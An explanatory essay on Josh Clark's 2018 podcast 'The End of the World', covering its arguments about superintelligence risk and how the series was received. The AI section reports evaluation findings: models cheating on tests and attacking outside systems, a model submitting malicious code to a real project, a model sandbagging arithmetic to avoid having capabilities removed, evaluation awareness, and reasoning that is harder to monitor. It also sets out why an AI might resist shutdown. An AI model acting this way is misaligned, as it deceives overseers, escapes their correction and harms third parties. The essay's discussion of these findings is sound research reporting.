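Clark asks listeners to imagine a Netflix recommender that becomes superintelligent. Recommending films is harmless, and he told TechRadar that a superintelligent Google Translate would pose no inherent danger either. Either system would become dangerous when it needed something that people also need. It might clear rainforests to make room for servers, and people would probably lose the resulting conflict.

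In Bostrom's best-known version, from 2003, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips ends up turning the Earth and then much of space into paperclip factories. The story depends on two claims, neither of which requires the machine to be malicious or even conscious. The first is that intelligence doesn't bring good values with it, so a very clever machine could have a stupid goal. The second is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, more materials and no interference.

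Language models seem to be strong evidence against this picture. If an office manager asks one to order paperclips, it interprets that as a request for a few boxes. It was trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including much about what people mean when they leave things unsaid. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, argued that GPT-4 could already judge everyday moral questions about as well as most people. Getting human values into a machine therefore looked much easier than Bostrom and others had suggested.

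The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand people perfectly well and not care. On this view, a model's good answers to moral questions are evidence of what it knows, but what matters is which considerations drive its behaviour.

There is now some evidence for their side. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The Decoder reported that models looked up solutions online and attacked systems outside the test. In a worse case in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during one of the institute's tests. The institute replayed the scenario, and *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published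 that October, reports that the model didn't attack less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person. When asked separately, though, the model often said that attacking would be harmful.

That is uncomfortably close to knowing and not caring. But cheating on a test is far less extreme than wanting to turn the planet into paperclips, and the institute thinks training methods strongly affect how much a model cheats, so developers can reduce it. The fear that a machine would misread a simple request now looks weak, but there is much more support than in 2018 for the fear that training could reward the wrong behaviour.

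### Teaching a machine to care

Clark doesn't think containment would safely hold an AI far more intelligent than the people guarding it. He puts his hope in friendliness, AI theorists' term for an AI's built-in concern for human well-being. On StarTalk he explained it as caring about humans "as much as a machine can care", and warned against assuming it would appear by itself as machines became more intelligent.

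It is hard to decide which values to build into an AI because people disagree about them. Clark added in his TechRadar interview that people are bad at explaining what they want even when they agree. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a solution called coherent extrapolated volition. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act on those wants only where they agreed.

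This avoids permanently building the prejudices of one generation or company into a machine. But nobody knows whether better-informed people would agree, and someone still has to decide what counts as thinking more clearly, which is partly a question of values. The machine would also have to make the prediction honestly, so its designers would already need to have solved much of the problem.

The episode also discusses brain emulation, scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. Such a copy might have human values, along with human vanity and ambition. Brain emulation remains far off. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring map alone isn't enough to run a working copy.

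AI companies have settled for something cruder than either idea. They train models on people's ratings of their answers and on written principles. This works well enough for products that hundreds of millions of people use, but it doesn't work reliably. "Alignment is not solved," Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from UK AISI.

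Clark told TechRadar that the first step was to get researchers to admit that the problem was real, and that has largely happened. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Clark also complained to Tyson that work on making AI friendly wasn't keeping up with work on making it intelligent, and he could make the same complaint in 2026.

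### Why people might not switch it off

Clark explains why people might not switch off a harmful AI. They would first have to notice the danger, and a superintelligence could conceal its abilities until it was too late to stop it. Even without a survival instinct, a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then finish its task.

Current models often recognise when someone is testing them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) uses the term "evaluation awareness" for this and for the ability to behave differently as a result. In one set of tests by the UK institute, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring, but it doesn't mean that the model was hiding anything, since students also usually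 try harder when they know they are taking an exam.

Hiding an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, is closer to Clark's fear. In 2024, Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet arithmetic problems along with documents suggesting that the model's developers would remove some of its abilities if it scored highly. The model's accuracy fell from 99 per cent to 34 per cent. Because the researchers set up the incentive, the experiment shows that a model can sandbag, but not how often models do so unprompted.

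They could tell it was deliberate partly because the model wrote out its reasoning, which no one in the episode predicted. Many models now plan in ordinary language before they act, and developers use other models to read those plans and block harmful actions. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, attributes much of what is known about sandbagging to such written reasoning.

This advantage may not last. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI are weakening, and Taylor and colleagues found that some are weakening faster than they had expected. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model that does more of its reasoning silently isn't necessarily concealing anything, but it would be harder to catch if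 it were. Clark's scenario still requires a machine with a lasting hidden plan, and these findings don't establish that any current model has one.

### Pressure to skimp on safety

Finally, Clark worries that companies will skimp on safety because the first to build a very capable AI stands to make a fortune. OpenAI had warned in its April 2018 charter of a similar race without time for adequate precautions. IAPS warns that competition may also push developers towards models that don't reason in readable language, which would take away one of the best ways of checking them.

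The pressure also affected Anthropic's dealings with METR, though less obviously. The company gave outside researchers extensive access to its private data, which a firm that cared only about winning would be unlikely to do. It then removed much of their best evidence from the published assessment because publishing it could "accelerate other AI developers". Removing it may well have been safer than risking a faster race, but the public now has to take on trust much of the evidence about how close Good's explosion might be.

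## How was the series received, and did it spread the idea of existential risk?

Listeners who rated *The End of the World* liked it very much, while professional critics mostly ignored it. iHeartMedia does not appear to have published a download figure, so nobody outside the company knows how many people heard it. Some listeners certainly learned about existential risk from Clark, but there is no good evidence of how many did or what they did afterwards.

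### The missing audience figures

No chart position or download count from late 2018 is traceable, whether from Apple, a chart-tracking company or iHeartMedia. The publisher presumably has the numbers. Podnews, a podcast news site, lists Omny Studio in its directory as the series' hosting service and notes that Omny compiles download statistics for the series.

Podtrac, a company that measures podcast audiences, ranked the top ten new podcasts of 2018 by average American downloads per episode. The list, published by RAIN News, included two other iHeartRadio shows, *Happy Face* and *Unobscured*, but not Clark's. That suggests his audience was smaller than theirs, but his series started late in the year. It was too early for Podtrac's *Top 20 New Podcasts of 2019*, which considered only shows that began on or after 1 December 2018. If the 2018 ranking stopped counting on 30 November, the series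 had little more than three weeks to collect downloads.

Even a good chart position from those weeks would be hard to interpret. A month before the launch, Quah (2018), who wrote the podcast industry newsletter *Hot Pod*, described complaints that people were buying automated scripts to push their shows up Apple's charts. He had long thought the charts unreliable and wrote that "chart-topping" meant very little. Getting into the charts at some point was also fairly easy. Zohrob (2018), in *The Best Podcasts of 2018*, counted about 4,200 shows that had reached Apple's American top 400 that year.

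In mid-2026 the series ranked 109th in Apple's American science chart, 123rd in the British one and 94th in the Japanese one, according to Rephonic, a podcast database. Those are respectable places for a programme that finished in 2018, and they suggest that new people are still finding it, but they don't show how many. Apple ranks shows by a secret formula that combines listening, new followers and how often people finish episodes, and it warns that its charts are "not a measure of the largest podcasts by listenership".

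### What the ratings measure

The series averages 4.9 out of 5, according to Pod Engine, another podcast database, based on 6,477 ratings on Apple Podcasts in the United States and 1,529 on Spotify. Rephonic counted about 10,500 ratings across several platforms in mid-2026.

These totals count only people who left a rating, and nobody knows what share of the audience that is. The audience was about 105,000 if one listener in ten rated the series, and 2.1 million if one in 200 did. The average rating may also be skewed upward, because people who dislike the first episode of a ten-part serial tend to stop listening without rating it, and many of those who carried on already liked Clark.

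The number of ratings has also nearly stopped growing. The series averaged nearly 1,500 new ratings a year until 2025, when the total was 10,379, but it gained only between 70 and 170 in roughly the next year.

Chartable, a company that tracked podcast charts and reviews, kept two listener reviews from launch day. A British listener wrote that "everything about this series is great" when only three of the ten episodes were out. Other reviewers praise the music and Clark's voice, and several have heard the whole series more than once. A reviewer on Apple Podcasts called it "strangely soothing" and had been returning to it for about a year.

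Clark can't have been aiming for that, since he wanted to alarm people enough to make them act. His calm voice may still have kept some listening to a subject they would otherwise have avoided. Few reviewers mention doing anything as a result, although an American wrote in 2022 that the series had left "lots to think about and research on my own".

### Critics and publicity

The only review by a named critic that is easy to find came out a year after the series. Gabriella Rackoff (2019), a brand strategist writing for the podcast company Quill, liked Clark's low-key, factual manner and dry humour, and recommended trying at least the first episode, on the Fermi paradox. She wrote that the series has "no guests and no interviews", but that episode includes interviews with three people, so her review is a poor guide to anything beyond the tone.

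No newspaper review of the series has surfaced, nor has an unfavourable review of any kind. Zohrob combined 25 lists of the year's best podcasts, from publications including *The New York Times* and *The New Yorker*, and found that scripted documentaries dominated the critics' favourites. Most of those, however, were investigations of a crime or scandal. Clark's series was not, and it was still coming out while many critics were choosing their lists. The lack of hostile reviews therefore does not show that critics approved, and it meant that nobody with a public platform tested the series' argument.

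Most of the coverage was publicity. The trade magazine Radio Ink recommended the series as a way to "give your brain a good workout", then repeated iHeartMedia's announcement almost word for word. TechRadar's interview was longer and more useful, but it quoted nobody who disagreed with Clark. It named the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz among those who feared losing a conflict with a superintelligence, although Horvitz had told an interviewer in 2015 that he did not think people would lose control of AI.

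Clark also appeared on *Think Again*, the interview podcast of the website Big Think, and on *StarTalk* in February 2019. *StarTalk*'s audience was interested in science, though not necessarily in extinction. The show advertised a discussion of AI and other existential risks, and a comparison of the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*.

These appearances may not have widened the audience much. Rephonic lists five podcasts with a similar audience. Four of them, including *Stuff You Should Know*, belong to iHeartMedia, and the fifth is *Radiolab*. Clark seems to have reached mainly people who already listened to similar programmes. That would have suited his purpose, because these listeners were less likely than readers of Bostrom to have come across the subject before.

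### What people could already find

The idea of existential risk had been available to general readers for more than twenty years. In his 1996 book, also called *The End of the World*, the philosopher John Leslie put the chance of human extinction within five centuries at about 30 per cent. In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than even odds of lasting until 2100. Swedish educational television made a documentary about ten doomsday scenarios in 2010, and National Geographic and the European channel Arte showed it two years later.

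Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014, although it is a difficult book. Tim Urban's website *Wait But Why* was much easier to read. Urban explained the Fermi paradox and the Great Filter there in 2014, and in 2015 he wrote a long two-part essay on superintelligence that borrowed heavily from Bostrom. In February 2018 the animation channel Kurzgesagt released a video on why finding alien life would be bad news for humanity. Ord discussed the long-term future on *The 80,000 Hours Podcast* in 2017, but that show was made for people planning their careers around such problems.

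A curious person could have found most of Clark's ideas elsewhere. He joined them into one story, which began with the lack of any sign of alien life and ended with a request to the listener, and he told it to people who had come because they already knew his voice. Some of them probably knew part of the story too. In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults about AI that could do nearly all economically important work better than people. Twelve per cent expected the result to be extremely bad, possibly human extinction.

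### The books and podcasts that followed

Bryan Walsh, a former reporter and editor at *Time*, published *End Times* in August 2019. He covers many of the same dangers as Clark, but reports on them one at a time and gives nuclear war and climate change separate chapters. Clark classes both as survivable and gives neither an episode. Walsh's book makes it easier to weigh each danger separately, but Clark's series better shows why someone might care about all of them at once.

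Ord's *The Precipice* came out in March 2020. He was already writing it when Clark interviewed him, so listeners heard some of its reasoning more than a year before they could read it. The book is more careful than the podcast and puts a probability on each major danger. Readers can dispute a particular number more easily than Clark's general warning that extinction may come soon. The World Health Organization declared Covid-19 a pandemic in the same month, and the disease gave people a more pressing reason to think about catastrophe than any book or podcast.

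After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, popular accounts of existential risk concentrated on AI. *The Last Invention* (2025), a podcast series by the journalists Gregory Warner and Andy Mills, takes its title from I. J. Good's remark that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Clark used the same passage. He argued for one side, but Warner and Mills give a good deal of time both to people who want to build such machines quickly and to those who want to stop.

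*Are We Doomed?* followed in 2026. By May of that year, the NPR journalist Ben Bradford had also turned Katja Grace's argument that AI could destroy humanity into a 39-minute podcast. A guest from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning and research group, suggested what people should do. Grace recommended the podcast warmly in *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes* (2026) and wrote that she had "really wanted more good short accounts" of the problem. Clark's AI episode is 41 minutes long and had been free to hear since 2018. Grace may not have known of it, or may have thought it out of date, but it had evidently not become the standard introduction among people who work on the subject.

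### Looking for people it persuaded

The best-documented influence is that of the researchers on Clark. On 3 March 2022, he and Bryant released *How Effective Altruism Works*, an episode of Stuff You Should Know about a movement that uses evidence to find the most effective ways of helping others. *EA covered on Stuff You Should Know podcast*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the conversation. Clark spoke very highly of Ord, who helped to start the movement, because Ord's work had influenced *The End of the World* so much.

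The post's writer called the 2022 episode the best explanation of effective altruism for outsiders that they had heard, and planned to share it. This praise was for the episode, not the series. No post has turned up on the forum or Reddit in which someone credits the series with bringing them to existential risk.

Clark brought little of the subject back to his much larger programme in the 2022 episode. He and Bryant spent under three minutes of the 54-minute episode on longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a priority. Clark explained that many philosophers had devoted their careers to existential risk because of the vast number of future lives at stake. Bryant added that they "dabble in AI and stuff like that". Neither asked listeners to do anything about extinction, and the episode ended with an appeal for donations to charity. The episode was about giving,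 though, and Clark did defend the movement against what he saw as unfair attacks.

Clark has not made a second series, although several reviewers asked for one. The podcast's feed still ends with the epilogue on the simulation argument. When he and Bryant were guests on the podcast *Part-Time Genius* in October 2025, the advertised subject was how to be curious for a living, according to Apple's list of his appearances.

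The lack of grateful posts on the Effective Altruism Forum does not settle how much the series achieved, and a few such posts would not either, because people who write there are a tiny and unusual part of any podcast's audience. A listener who began to worry about laboratory accidents because of Clark might write to a politician or bring it up at dinner without ever visiting the forum. Memory is also unreliable, so somebody who heard Clark in 2018, read Ord in 2020 and tried ChatGPT in 2022 could honestly name any of the three as the start of their interest.

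Surveys provide slightly better evidence. The research group Rethink Priorities asks people in the effective altruism movement where they first heard of it, and Sam Harris's podcast has come up often enough to stand out. But those surveys miss people who take extinction seriously without joining the movement. To measure Clark's effect, someone would have had to survey his listeners and similar people who never heard the series, both before and after it came out and again a few years later. Nobody seems to have done so, and it is too late to start, because almost everyone has since heard about the dangers of AI elsewhere.
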